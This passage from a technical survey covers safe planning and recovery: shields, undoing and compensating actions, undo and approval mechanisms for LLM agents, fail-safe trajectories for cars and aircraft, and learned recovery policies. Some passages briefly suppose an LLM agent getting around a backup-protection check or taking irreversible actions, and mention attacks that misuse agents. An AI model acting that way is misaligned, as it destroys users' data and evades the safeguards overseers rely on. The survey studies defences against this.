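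For a factory robot that works near people, a safety guarantee is usually worth a detour. But if the strictest shield blocks nearly every action, the people responsible have to decide which risk they accept and for how long, using the risks the planner calculates.

### Errors in the model and convenient assumptions

All these results depend on the model. If the model left out the robot's drift on the five-by-five grid, the computation would keep all nine inner cells, even if the robot couldn't stand still. The shield would then let the robot drive along the edge of the inner square, where any move might make it drift into the outer ring. A model that includes probabilities can also get them wrong. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict guarantee during both training and use, but only if the probabilities that matter for safety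 are known.

Developers can estimate the set from data instead. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to enlarge the set and a separate batch to certify it. The separation matters because a set that grew to fit one batch may look safe on that batch by chance. The method also needs an initial shield, so someone must know at least a few safe states and actions beforehand.

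Deleting a state rules out moves that might lead there, but assuming that the state never occurs can allow them. Once the computation has deleted the corners of the inner square, it no longer permits any move from the centre, because each might end in a corner. Suppose a developer instead assumes that the robot is never in a corner. The planner then doesn't have to plan for the corners, and if it checks only whether the next cell is in the inner square, it will let the robot move right from the centre. If the robot drifts, it ends up in a corner, where the policy has no entry and any move might take it into the outer ring.

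A developer can test such an assumption by checking whether any permitted action or modelled event leads from a state the policy covers to one it excludes. On this grid, the assumption would fail because the move from the centre leads to an excluded state.

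## Planning with actions that can be undone

The methods described so far need a model of everything that might happen. A program that manages files, travel bookings or cloud servers rarely has one, but it may still recover from its own mistakes by undoing them. An action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to exactly the state before it.

Eiter, Erdem and Faber point out in *On Reversing Actions* that the state to return to is generally unknown, so undoing actions can't generally be treated as ordinary planning with the earlier state as the goal.

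### One way back or several

Three of the factory robot's actions show how reversibility can vary:

- Driving to workstation 2 always starts in the corridor, so driving to the corridor undoes it, whatever the battery, load and belt. Researchers call such an action uniformly reversible, because one undo sequence works from every state.
- Driving to the corridor can start at the charger or at either workstation. Each starting point has its own way back, so no single sequence works for all of them.
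- Charging is irreversible, because no action in the model drains the battery.

After the robot drives to the corridor, its current state doesn't show where it came from, so it needs a record of where it was to undo the move correctly. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses a quick test for this problem. If an action changes a variable and its precondition doesn't fix that variable's earlier value, different earlier states can lead to the same later one, and no single undo policy can return to all of them. Overwriting a file fails this test, because the new contents don't show what the old ones were.

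An irreversible action can be harmless, as charging shows, and undoing an action can be harmful. If the robot stops its belt in the corridor, undoing that would restart the belt and bring back the violation. The robot can also restore safety without returning to any earlier state, by driving to workstation 2 with the belt running. Returning to an earlier state is therefore a recovery only if that state was safe, and even then it may be more than safety requires.

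### What an undo costs

Like planning, deciding whether an action is reversible is PSPACE-hard if the undo sequence can have any length. In *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (2004), Eiter, Erdem and Faber do the hard computation in advance, using a planner to build a library of undo sequences. While the system is running, a polynomial-time algorithm uses the library to assemble an undo sequence for the actions the system has just taken.

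Planners often describe many actions with one schema, such as "move block x onto block y". Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) studied the reversibility of whole schemas and found that some questions about it are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case.

Even if an action can be undone, the undo may use too many resources to be useful. Canonaco and colleagues therefore calculate two budgets for undoing an action with uncertain outcomes. Whatever the outcome, the weak budget is enough if every step of the undo goes well, and the strong budget is enough even if every step goes as badly as it can. If the undo might have to repeat some steps, it still succeeds eventually under the fairness assumption, but its strong budget is unlimited.

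The paper's example is a shopping agent that finds an item, adds it to a cart and places an order. Every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item can fail because the item has become unavailable. In either case the agent can get back to the earlier state with one action, by removing the item from the cart if adding it succeeded or searching again if it failed. The strong budget for adding an item is therefore 1.

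An order is harder to undo. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent cancels the order, searches again and puts the item back in the cart, for a total cost of 3. If the item has shipped, the agent has to return it first, and the total is 12. Putting the item back in the cart can fail any number of times, so the strong budget is unlimited.

But this is only because the definition requires a return to the exact earlier state, with the item in the cart. A user who regrets an order probably just wants the money back. In the model, a single cancellation or return achieves that at a cost of at most 10.

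Canonaco and colleagues also tested 1,871 actions from 20 planning domains, looking for undo policies that work from every state.

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed undo at a limited cost | 383 |
| Guaranteed undo under fairness, with no cost limit found | 506 |
| Undo possible, but no guarantee found | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Not settled | 813 |

Every action had a cost of 1, and the undos with a limited cost never cost more than 2. The second row is weak evidence about planning in general, because 504 of its 506 actions come from a single domain. Some of those actions may also have a lower-cost undo that the search missed, since it considered only the variables in each action's precondition. The tests left the reversibility of 43% of the actions unknown, so an agent also needs a rule for such actions. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask a human before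 taking any action without an acceptable strong budget.

### Compensation

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. If one change fails, the database restores its state from before the first change. A transaction is impractical for booking a trip because several companies would have to keep their records locked until the customer decides.

The usual alternative is the saga pattern, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends for AI agents. A saga splits a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with a compensating transaction, such as cancelling a flight to compensate for booking it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. A compensation may not restore the exact earlier state (the airline may keep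 a fee, for example), and some effects have no compensation.

Simmonds, Ben-David and Chechik combined compensation with planning in *Optimizing Computation of Recovery Plans for BPEL Applications* (2010). BPEL is a language for building applications out of web services, which may belong to different companies. Their framework checks a running application against a set of rules and stops it just before it would break one. It then computes several recovery plans and lets the user choose one.

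Their test case is a travel booking system with three rules:

- The flight and hotel dates must match.
- A customer who asks for a rental car must get one.
- The customer must not choose ground transport before the system has reserved a flight.

In one run, the system holds a hotel room, finds no flights for those dates and asks the customer for new dates. Nobody updates the hotel dates, and the system compares the dates only after it has booked everything.

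To recover, the planner compensates for recent steps until it reaches a point where the run could continue differently, such as a choice by the user or a call to a service that might answer differently the second time. The run had 13 such points, which gave 13 plans. The two useful plans were to rebook the flight for the original dates and to rebook the hotel for the new ones. The mistake happened early and the system detected it late, so these plans had to undo many steps and ranked only 11th and 12th. Simmonds and colleagues then removed the points where repeating a call couldn't change the rest of the run. This left 8 plans, with the useful ones in 6th and 7th place.

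In another run, no car is available at the hotel. The planner has to undo part of the run and find another way to reserve a car. It could try the hotel again, or cancel the airport shuttle and rent a car at the airport. But some of the plans it finds break another rule. One cancels the flight, fails to book a new one and picks a car at the airport anyway. A second filter removes such plans by checking each plan against the safety rules.

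| Maximum plan length | All plans | Irrelevant points removed | Unsafe plans removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60 | 41 | 32 | 23 |
| 30 | 68 | 41 | 38 | 23 |

Simmonds and colleagues write that the safety filter reduced the number of plans from over 60 to 41, but in their results, 41 is the count for the other filter. The safety filter alone left fewer than 41, and the two filters together left 23. That is still a lot for a customer to read, although the best plans were near the top in this run.

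A more serious limitation is that the safety filter checks the steps before the turning point followed by the new route, as if the steps in between had never happened. If the hotel has since given the cancelled room to somebody else, the filter doesn't account for that.

### Undo for AI agents

Compensation is harder for AI agents based on large language models because nobody specifies their steps in advance. The SagaLLM system lets the model choose the compensating actions and their inputs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises this because the model can hallucinate both.

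Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented an early design in *GoEX*, a program that carries out an agent's commands. They argue that people often find it easier to check the result of a command than to check the command beforehand, as long as they can undo the result. GoEx supports this in several ways:

- For web services, it pairs each action with an undo action. Developers can supply the pairs, or the LLM can propose them. GoEx records whether a proposed undo worked, so the LLM should be wrong at most once about each action.
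- For databases, it can keep a transaction open until the user approves the result. This guarantees an undo but reduces performance.
- For files, it can save versions with Git, a version control program, but only inside one folder.
- For actions without a reliable undo, it limits the damage by restricting access. An agent that has to send a Slack message gets the credentials for Slack but not for the user's bank.

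The LLM can also write the undo for a database or file operation. GoEx then runs the operation and its undo in an isolated test environment and compares the result with the original state. For databases, however, the LLM also writes the small test database, so it may leave out the case in which its undo fails. Even one failed undo can be unacceptable if the action deletes something important. Patil and colleagues describe a design and don't report how often its undos succeed.

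Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) did measure the value of undo, in *STRATUS*. STRATUS is a group of LLM agents that repair failures in cloud systems. It scores how bad a state s is:

μ(s) = w₁ · alerts + w₂ · broken service agreements + w₃ · unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a complete crash has an infinite score. Each repair attempt has three steps:

1. Record the current state.
2. Run up to 20 commands.
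3. Calculate the score again. If it is no higher than before, keep the changes. Otherwise, undo them in reverse order.

The system may get worse during an attempt, which raises its score. In one example, the score rises from 12 to 18 while an agent moves work off a machine, then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the changes and the score returns to 15. Because no attempt ends with a higher score than it started with, the score never ends up above its initial value, however many attempts fail.

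This proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that an undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore rejects commands that have no undo or replaces them with ones that do. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo for every change is not yet possible and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. If a command destroyed data without setting off an alert, the score wouldn't rise and STRATUS would keep the change. The guarantee also applies only between attempts, and customers would notice the rise from 12 to 18 during an attempt.

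Chen and colleagues compared three versions on 13 repair problems, all using the language model GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 |

Retrying barely helped STRATUS unless it first undid the failed attempt. The test had only 13 problems and used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the gap is large and all three versions used the same model. STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 problems, and the best competing agent solved 6. STRATUS also solved 9 of a second set of 18 problems, but this result is less convincing because in eight problems it relied on restarting the failed components, which cleared the test's artificial faults but often doesn't clear real ones.

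Some later designs prepare the undo more thoroughly. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool has one part that saves whatever an undo will need, one that carries out the action, and one that reverses it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves a copy of its contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) has a stricter rule than STRATUS for keeping changes. They must meet the task's conditions and preserve every condition that has to stay true, which could include a safety condition.

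Rollback mechanisms are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found them in only 27 of 435 works.

### A deleted file, an email and a payment

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore that state without help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. The table applies these conditions to three common actions.

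| Action | Earlier state on record | Agent can restore it alone | Nobody outside affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a private file to a backup | Yes | Yes, while the backup exists | Yes |
| Sending an email | Yes | No | No |
| Making a payment | Yes | No | No |

The file is the easiest case, but restoring it can still destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a file that an agent edited and somebody else later changed. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change every time. Another method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's if the two were in different paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged.

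The same problem arose with a database. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table. This returned the database to its initial state, so a test that compared only the initial and final states would count it as a perfect recovery, even though the row was gone.

The agent may also be able to delete the backup. While both copies exist, the loss of either is recoverable, but once only one is left, deleting it is permanent. A planner can prevent this by requiring, as in Weld and Etzioni's disk-cleaning example, that every file be either on disk or on tape. An LLM agent that writes its own commands might get around such a check, so it is safer to store the backup where the agent can read it but not change or delete it. The backup also has to last until someone notices a mistake. CoAgent deletes its saved data as soon as an agent's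 changes become permanent, so it can't undo a mistake that somebody notices the next day.

Patil and colleagues consider deleting a Slack message an undo, whereas Waghmare and Sufi classify delivery to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the message later. The second view is better for safety because deleting a message doesn't make people forget it or reverse what they did after reading it. Sending a correction may help, but it compensates for the message rather than undoing it.

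Sending an email can be fully undone only before delivery. If the system holds each email for ten minutes, cancelling one during that time leaves no trace outside the system. But the delay is useful only if somebody checks the email before it goes out.

A refund can usually compensate for a payment, but the agent can't issue one alone because the recipient or a bank has to cooperate. CoAgent treats payments and external emails as unrecoverable. When several agents work at once, it delays an agent's payments and external emails until the agents ahead of it in CoAgent's order have made their changes permanent, so a conflict with them can't require reversing a payment.

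If a system restores an agent to a checkpoint from before a payment, the agent won't remember paying and may pay again. As *ACRFence* (2026) explains, restoring a checkpoint can't undo effects outside the system. The system therefore has to keep its record of payments separate from the checkpoint and consult it before each new payment.

### Asking before an irreversible action

An agent can ask for approval before taking an action it can't undo. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. Their program asks for approval before actions in the last three classes and treats unknown actions as irreversible. A backup makes an action count as restorable only if the system has confirmed the backup beforehand.

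They applied these rules to records of 2,158 earlier agent runs, some of which included attacks that tried to misuse the agent. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their program would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that requires approval for every action that changes something would have covered 18. Their program covered the other 11 because it treats web requests as a possible way to leak data.

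The classes did not reduce the number of interruptions. In 1,209 harmless runs, the program would have interrupted the user for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption. People who have to approve that many actions may stop reading the requests carefully.

Agreeing on the classes is also hard. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. A single label can also be wrong in some situations. The draft rates saving a change in Git as restorable, but during a merge, the documented undo restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. Developers therefore need to test each undo under realistic conditions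 and shouldn't rely on an agent's own claim about whether a rollback is possible.

A planner could ask fewer questions by reordering its actions. For instance, a travel agent program could place all its holds first, since it can release them, and ask the customer once before paying for everything. Until it pays, it can undo any mistake, and the customer can check the whole trip instead of approving each step.

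## Keeping a fallback manoeuvre available in continuous control

A program can cancel a reservation, but a car that is too close to a wall to stop can't return to where it was a second ago. Its position and speed change continuously, and momentum limits how quickly its controller (the program that commands the engine, brakes and steering) can change them. The controller therefore has to keep a fallback available at all times, which is a prepared manoeuvre or controller that brings the system to a safe state when normal operation can't continue.

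The simplest fallback for a car is to brake. At speed v and deceleration a, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is 25 m on a dry road where it can brake at 8 m/s², and 50 m on a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s². If the road ahead is free for 40 m, the car can stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one, even though its position and speed are the same in both cases and it hasn't hit anything yet.

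### Accepting a command only if a fallback remains

Several methods for cars, aircraft and drones follow the same rule. The controller accepts a new command only if a verified fallback will still exist after that command. Otherwise it carries out the fallback it already has.

Suppose the car on the dry road gets a new command every half second, and each command is to keep going at 20 m/s. The first would use up 10 of the 40 free metres. That leaves 30 m, and the car needs 25 m to stop, so the controller accepts it. The second would leave only 20 m, so the controller rejects it and brakes. The car stops 5 m before the obstacle, however bad the program issuing the commands is.

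*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) presents the rule as a proof by induction. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory (a trajectory is a path with a speed for each moment). At each step, it looks for a trajectory that will leave it a fail-safe manoeuvre at the next step. If it finds none, it switches to the fail-safe trajectory from the previous step.

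According to the same work, a fallback that brakes gently is more comfortable but takes longer, so the car has to predict traffic further ahead and will reject more commands that would have been safe. Its evaluation used 4 m/s² as a compromise. A car with that fallback has to be as cautious on a dry road as a car with a harder-braking fallback has to be on a wet one.

The rule also limits speed where visibility is poor. If the sensors can see 40 m ahead and something may be standing just out of view, the car must be able to stop within 40 m. It can then drive at most 25 m/s with the hard fallback and 18 m/s with the gentle one.

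### Recursive feasibility in model predictive control

A model predictive controller plans a short time ahead, carries out only the first step of the plan, and then plans again from the new state. Recursive feasibility means that if the controller has a valid plan now, it will have one at every later step.

A fallback manoeuvre doesn't automatically stay available. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s on the wet road, 65 m from a wall. Its planner looks two seconds ahead, replans every half second, and holds the car's speed constant unless that would cause a collision within those two seconds.

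| Time | Distance to the wall | Distance needed to stop | Collision-free plan for two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 65 m | 50 m | yes |
| 0.5 s | 55 m | 50 m | yes |
| 1 s | 45 m | 50 m | yes |
| 1.5 s | 35 m | 50 m | yes, by braking |
| 2 s | 25.5 m | 40.5 m | no |

At 0.75 seconds, the car passes the last point where it could still stop, but the planner keeps finding valid plans until 1.5 seconds because it plans only two seconds ahead and stopping takes five.

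The usual solution is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, which is a controlled invariant set with a simple terminal controller that keeps the system inside it. For the car, the set could contain all states where it stands still in front of the wall, and the terminal controller would keep the brakes on. The plan also has to be long enough to reach the set.

The proof of recursive feasibility then constructs the next plan from the current one:

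1. The current plan has commands u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ and ends in a state xₙ in the terminal set.
2. The system carries out u₀ and arrives in the state the plan predicted.
3. The remaining commands u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ still lead to xₙ without breaking any limit, because they are part of the old plan.
4. One more command from the terminal controller keeps the system in the terminal set.

The old plan, shifted by one step and extended by one command, is therefore a valid new plan. The planner may find a better one, but it always has at least this one. If the planner runs out of computing time, the controller can use the shifted plan.

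The guarantee depends on step 2. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the car won't be where the plan predicted, and the rest of the plan may fail. Robust versions of the method plan for the worst case within stated bounds. For example, if the brakes may be 10% weaker than the nominal 8 m/s², the controller should calculate with 7.2 m/s² and reserve about 28 m instead of 25 m to stop from 20 m/s.

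### States where a collision is inevitable

In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which the system eventually collides with an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows, as defined in *Inevitable collision states*. *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. At walking pace, the set of these states contains little more than the collisions themselves, but it becomes much larger as speed increases. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs four times the distance to stop when it drives twice as fast.

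As in discrete planning, an escape may be possible but not guaranteed, for instance if it depends on another driver braking in time. A controller that avoids only the states where a collision is inevitable can therefore still enter states from which escape is not guaranteed.

Finding these states is hard. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either too cautious or don't properly guarantee safety, and it is generally impossible to ensure safety forever when obstacles move.

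Avoiding every state from which a collision is inevitable may be impractical, even when the set of those states is correct. According to *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, a robot among many people may have so many of these states around it that it has to stop and wait too often. The paper's method instead estimates the probability of a collision from each state and lets the robot accept a certain risk. Another option is passive safety, a weaker guarantee that the robot will be standing still if a collision occurs. This is reasonable for a slow indoor robot that people can walk around, but less so for a car on a motorway.

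### Reachability analysis and what it costs

A formula gives the limit for a car that only brakes, but most systems need a computation, usually reachability analysis. This computes which states a system can reach, given a set of starting states and the full range of possible inputs.

Running reachability analysis forwards shows where people might be. If a pedestrian walks at up to 2 m/s, they may be anywhere within 2 m of their starting point after one second and within 10 m after five. Running it backwards from the collision states shows which states the system has to avoid, much like the computation behind a shield. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, used this approach to enlarge obstacles by the states from which a robot can't avoid them. Earlier methods tested only a sample of possible commands, so they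 could miss an escape. The paper's example algorithm covers environments where nothing else moves.

The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. A common method divides each variable into small intervals and computes a result for every combination. With 100 intervals per variable, distance and speed give 10,000 combinations. Adding sideways position and heading raises that to 100 million. A drone model often has twelve variables, for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, giving 10²⁴ combinations, which is too many for any computer.

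Engineers therefore approximate, and to keep the guarantee they have to overestimate where other people might be and underestimate where their own system is safe. Both errors make the system more cautious than necessary. Over long prediction periods, the regions where people might be can grow until they block every route.

### Fail-safe trajectories in traffic

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, avoid much of this problem by verifying only the part of a plan that the car is about to need. Their program does the following in each planning cycle:

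1. An ordinary planner proposes an intended trajectory, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The program computes every position the others could legally reach.
3. It finds the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car still has a guaranteed escape. This is the time-to-react.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that ends where the car can stay safe indefinitely, for example standing still in a suitable place.
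5. If this works, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to the time-to-react, with the fail-safe trajectory attached. If not, it continues on the last trajectory that passed.

The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, so by induction it always has a verified trajectory. If it has begun a fail-safe trajectory, it can return to normal driving as soon as a new intended trajectory passes the check.

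The fail-safe trajectory brakes if that is enough and otherwise swerves into a neighbouring lane. Pek and Althoff's formulas show why both are useful. The table gives the formulas' results for a stationary obstacle, assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a sideways movement of 3.5 m, and the same maximum acceleration for braking and steering.

| Speed and road | Distance needed to brake | Distance needed to swerve |
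|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, dry | 9 m | 12 m |
| 20 m/s, dry | 31 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s, wet | 56 m | 32 m |

On the dry road, swerving needs less room than braking above about 15 m/s, and more below it. The car on the wet road with 40 m free may therefore still have a fallback if the next lane is empty.

The program is fast enough to run while driving because it treats movement along the lane and across it as two separate problems that solvers handle efficiently. In three driving scenarios, a check took between 13 and 26 milliseconds. Because it separates the two, the program can miss manoeuvres that combine hard braking with hard steering, but the car then still has its previous fail-safe trajectory.

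Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and wove from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it directly in front of the dummy. In others, the BMW swerved around a simulated car that cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian. The BMW remained safe in every experiment. An earlier paper, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), reports a similar result for recorded city traffic with a planner that ignored all other road users.

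These tests were fairly simple or took place in simulation. To see how often the program would intervene in dense traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driving a 17 km route near Munich four times and ran the check on the recordings. In the drive with the most interventions, the program failed to verify a new trajectory in 101 of 6,157 attempts, or 1.64%. They examined each case by hand. The case counts below are calculated from their percentages.

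| Why the check failed | Was intervention justified? | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the car ahead | yes | 26 |
| The sensors left too much uncertainty | yes | 18 |
| A pedestrian suddenly stepped onto the road | yes | 3 |
| The model lacked right-of-way rules | no | 33 |
| The solver failed to find a trajectory | no | 14 |
| A car drove off the mapped area | no | 7 |

Better traffic rules and a more reliable solver would remove most of the unjustified interventions. The longest of these would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. This is good evidence that the method isn't unbearably cautious, but weaker evidence for Pek and Althoff's claim that the method could drastically reduce accidents. The program never intervened during the real drives, and nobody can tell from the recordings which accidents it would have prevented.

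The guarantee also assumes that other people obey traffic rules. If somebody runs a red light, the car may crash, although its owner could then show that the other driver broke the law. Planning for every physically possible movement would protect against such drivers, but the car could then hardly use an ordinary two-way road, because an oncoming car can cross the centre line at any moment.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) applies the rule to a vehicle that chooses among several behaviours. Each behaviour must supply both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one, and a verifier checks that the fail-safe trajectory avoids everywhere others might be in the worst case.

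### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

A fallback can also be a controller prepared in advance. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. It has a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller keeps the system safe. The switch lets the complex controller act as long as its next command can't take the system out of that set, and otherwise gives control to the simple one.

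Runtime assurance means monitoring a system during operation and replacing its unsafe commands. Shielding is one form of it, used for a learner in a discrete model.

Simplex needs little computation at run time, and developers can change the complex controller without repeating the safety proof. But the set covers only what the chosen simple controller can handle. If that controller can only brake, it has to take over a car travelling at 20 m/s when an obstacle is still 31 m away, even if the next lane is free and the car could still swerve at 25 m. Designers also have to decide when to switch back. If the complex controller regains control at once, it may cause the same problem again, and the system may alternate between the two controllers.

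*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses a similar division under ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. A monitoring module called the Supervisor, developed to the standard's strictest level, checks driving software that doesn't meet the standard's requirements. This suits software that contains AI and changes often, because every update would otherwise need a new safety analysis. The Supervisor still needs an accurate picture of the road, and switching controllers doesn't help if the sensors miss an obstacle.

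### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best evidence from real use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. The pilot acts as the complex controller. Fighter pilots can fly into the ground because they lose consciousness in tight turns, become disoriented, or concentrate too hard on a target. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

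The system uses precise navigation and aircraft performance data to compare the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, as Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes. The pilot doesn't have to act but can override it.

An F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s loses 100 m of height every second. If it takes one second to level its wings, it loses 100 m during the roll and nearly 140 m during the pull-up, so it must start recovering at least roughly 240 m above flat ground.

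The system deliberately waits until the last instant to take over. Fighter pilots train close to the ground, so a system that intervened whenever they flew low would be a nuisance and perhaps a danger. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. In the example, a trigger at 500 m would leave more room for map errors, but it would also interrupt many dives from which the pilot was about to recover.

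Published counts of the aircraft and pilots it has saved vary, presumably because they date from different times. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin gives 12 and 13. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The system began to level the aircraft, and the student woke up in time to help pull out of the dive.

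All these figures come from organisations that developed the system, and none includes a comparison group. But an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would very likely have crashed, so most of the saves are probably real. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such deaths is harder to check. The US Navy seems convinced of the system's value. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

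One reason for this success is that the ground doesn't move. A related system that also prevents collisions between aircraft performed well in flight tests in 2017, but the laboratory reported that the system couldn't enter service because the aircraft lacked a fast, encrypted data link for exchanging their positions and speeds. Without this data, an aircraft can't reliably keep a fallback manoeuvre available for avoiding another aircraft.

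### Learning when and how to recover

All these methods need a model of how the system moves, which a robot that learns from camera images often lacks. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) replaces the proof with estimates learned from the robot's experience.

Their system has two policies. A task policy tries to complete the task and ignores safety, while a recovery policy tries to reduce the risk of a violation. A third component, the safety critic, estimates that risk for a state s and an action a:

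Q(s, a) = expected value of Σ γᵗ cₜ

Here cₜ is 1 if a violation occurs t steps later and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, which is at most 1, can give later violations less weight. If Q exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. A run ends at the first violation, so "recovery" here means turning back before a limit is broken, not returning to safety afterwards.

The discount γ and the threshold must be chosen carefully because together they determine how early the recovery policy takes over. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.2. A crash certain to happen in 20 steps then gets a risk of only 0.12, and the recovery policy takes over when 15 steps remain. If the robot needs 18 steps to stop, that is too late, even though the critic made no error.

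The critic needs examples of violations to learn from, so the researchers first collected some deliberately, for instance by steering a simulated robot into the nearest obstacle. They then trained both policies and the critic further while the robot worked. When the recovery policy replaces an action, the task policy has to learn to associate the result with the action it had proposed. Without this correction, the robot rarely completed its task.

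The Recovery RL paper compares its system with five earlier safe-learning methods in six simulated environments, and with two simpler methods on a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the robot, although the robot experiment had only three runs per method. For the task of pulling a block out from among others without toppling any, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for the initial training.

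These are good results for a system that learns from images, but the robot still breaks its limits during training. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery either started too late or took the wrong action. Thananjeyan and colleagues see this as useful because the system could call a human supervisor when the recovery policy takes over. For a fast robot, the call would have to come much earlier. They leave formal guarantees to future work.

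### Keeping several recoveries open while a language model decides

Sometimes a robot's controller models how the robot moves but leaves out other facts that matter for safety. A delivery drone's controller can calculate how to land on a roof, but it may have no variable for whether the roof is on fire. A large language model may detect the fire, but it may take several seconds to respond, and by then the drone could be too close to turn away.

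*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this delay with a system called AESOP. A small, fast language model compares each observation with records of normal flights. If the observation is unusual, the system queries a larger model on whether the drone should continue or go to one of several recovery sets, such as a car park or an open field. Each recovery set is a controlled invariant set, so the drone can stay there safely.

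The drone uses model predictive control and plans a tree of trajectories. One trajectory leads to its normal destination and one leads to each recovery set. Two constraints connect them:

- All trajectories start with the same command, so the next normal step always leaves the recoveries available.
- The recovery trajectories are identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take to answer.

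When the system detects something unusual, the drone follows the shared part of the recovery trajectories, so all of the recoveries remain possible until the model responds. In practice, the drone slows down and descends to give the model time.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the first plan is feasible, the drone never breaks its limits and can always reach at least one recovery set. If the language model chooses a recovery set, the drone reaches it within T + 1 steps of detecting the anomaly, where T is the length of the plan. The proof relies on recursive feasibility, with the recovery sets as terminal sets.

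In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the recovery set that the model chose. A method that kept a fallback but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that planned a recovery only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

The simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds and that the drone planned 4 seconds ahead, but when Sinha and colleagues measured real answers over a network, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the simulated drone would travel 47 m while waiting for GPT-4. Both models are now old, so a developer would have to measure the delay again. The proof needs an upper limit on the delay, K, not an average, and a drone with a larger K has to plan further ahead and keep more room around it.

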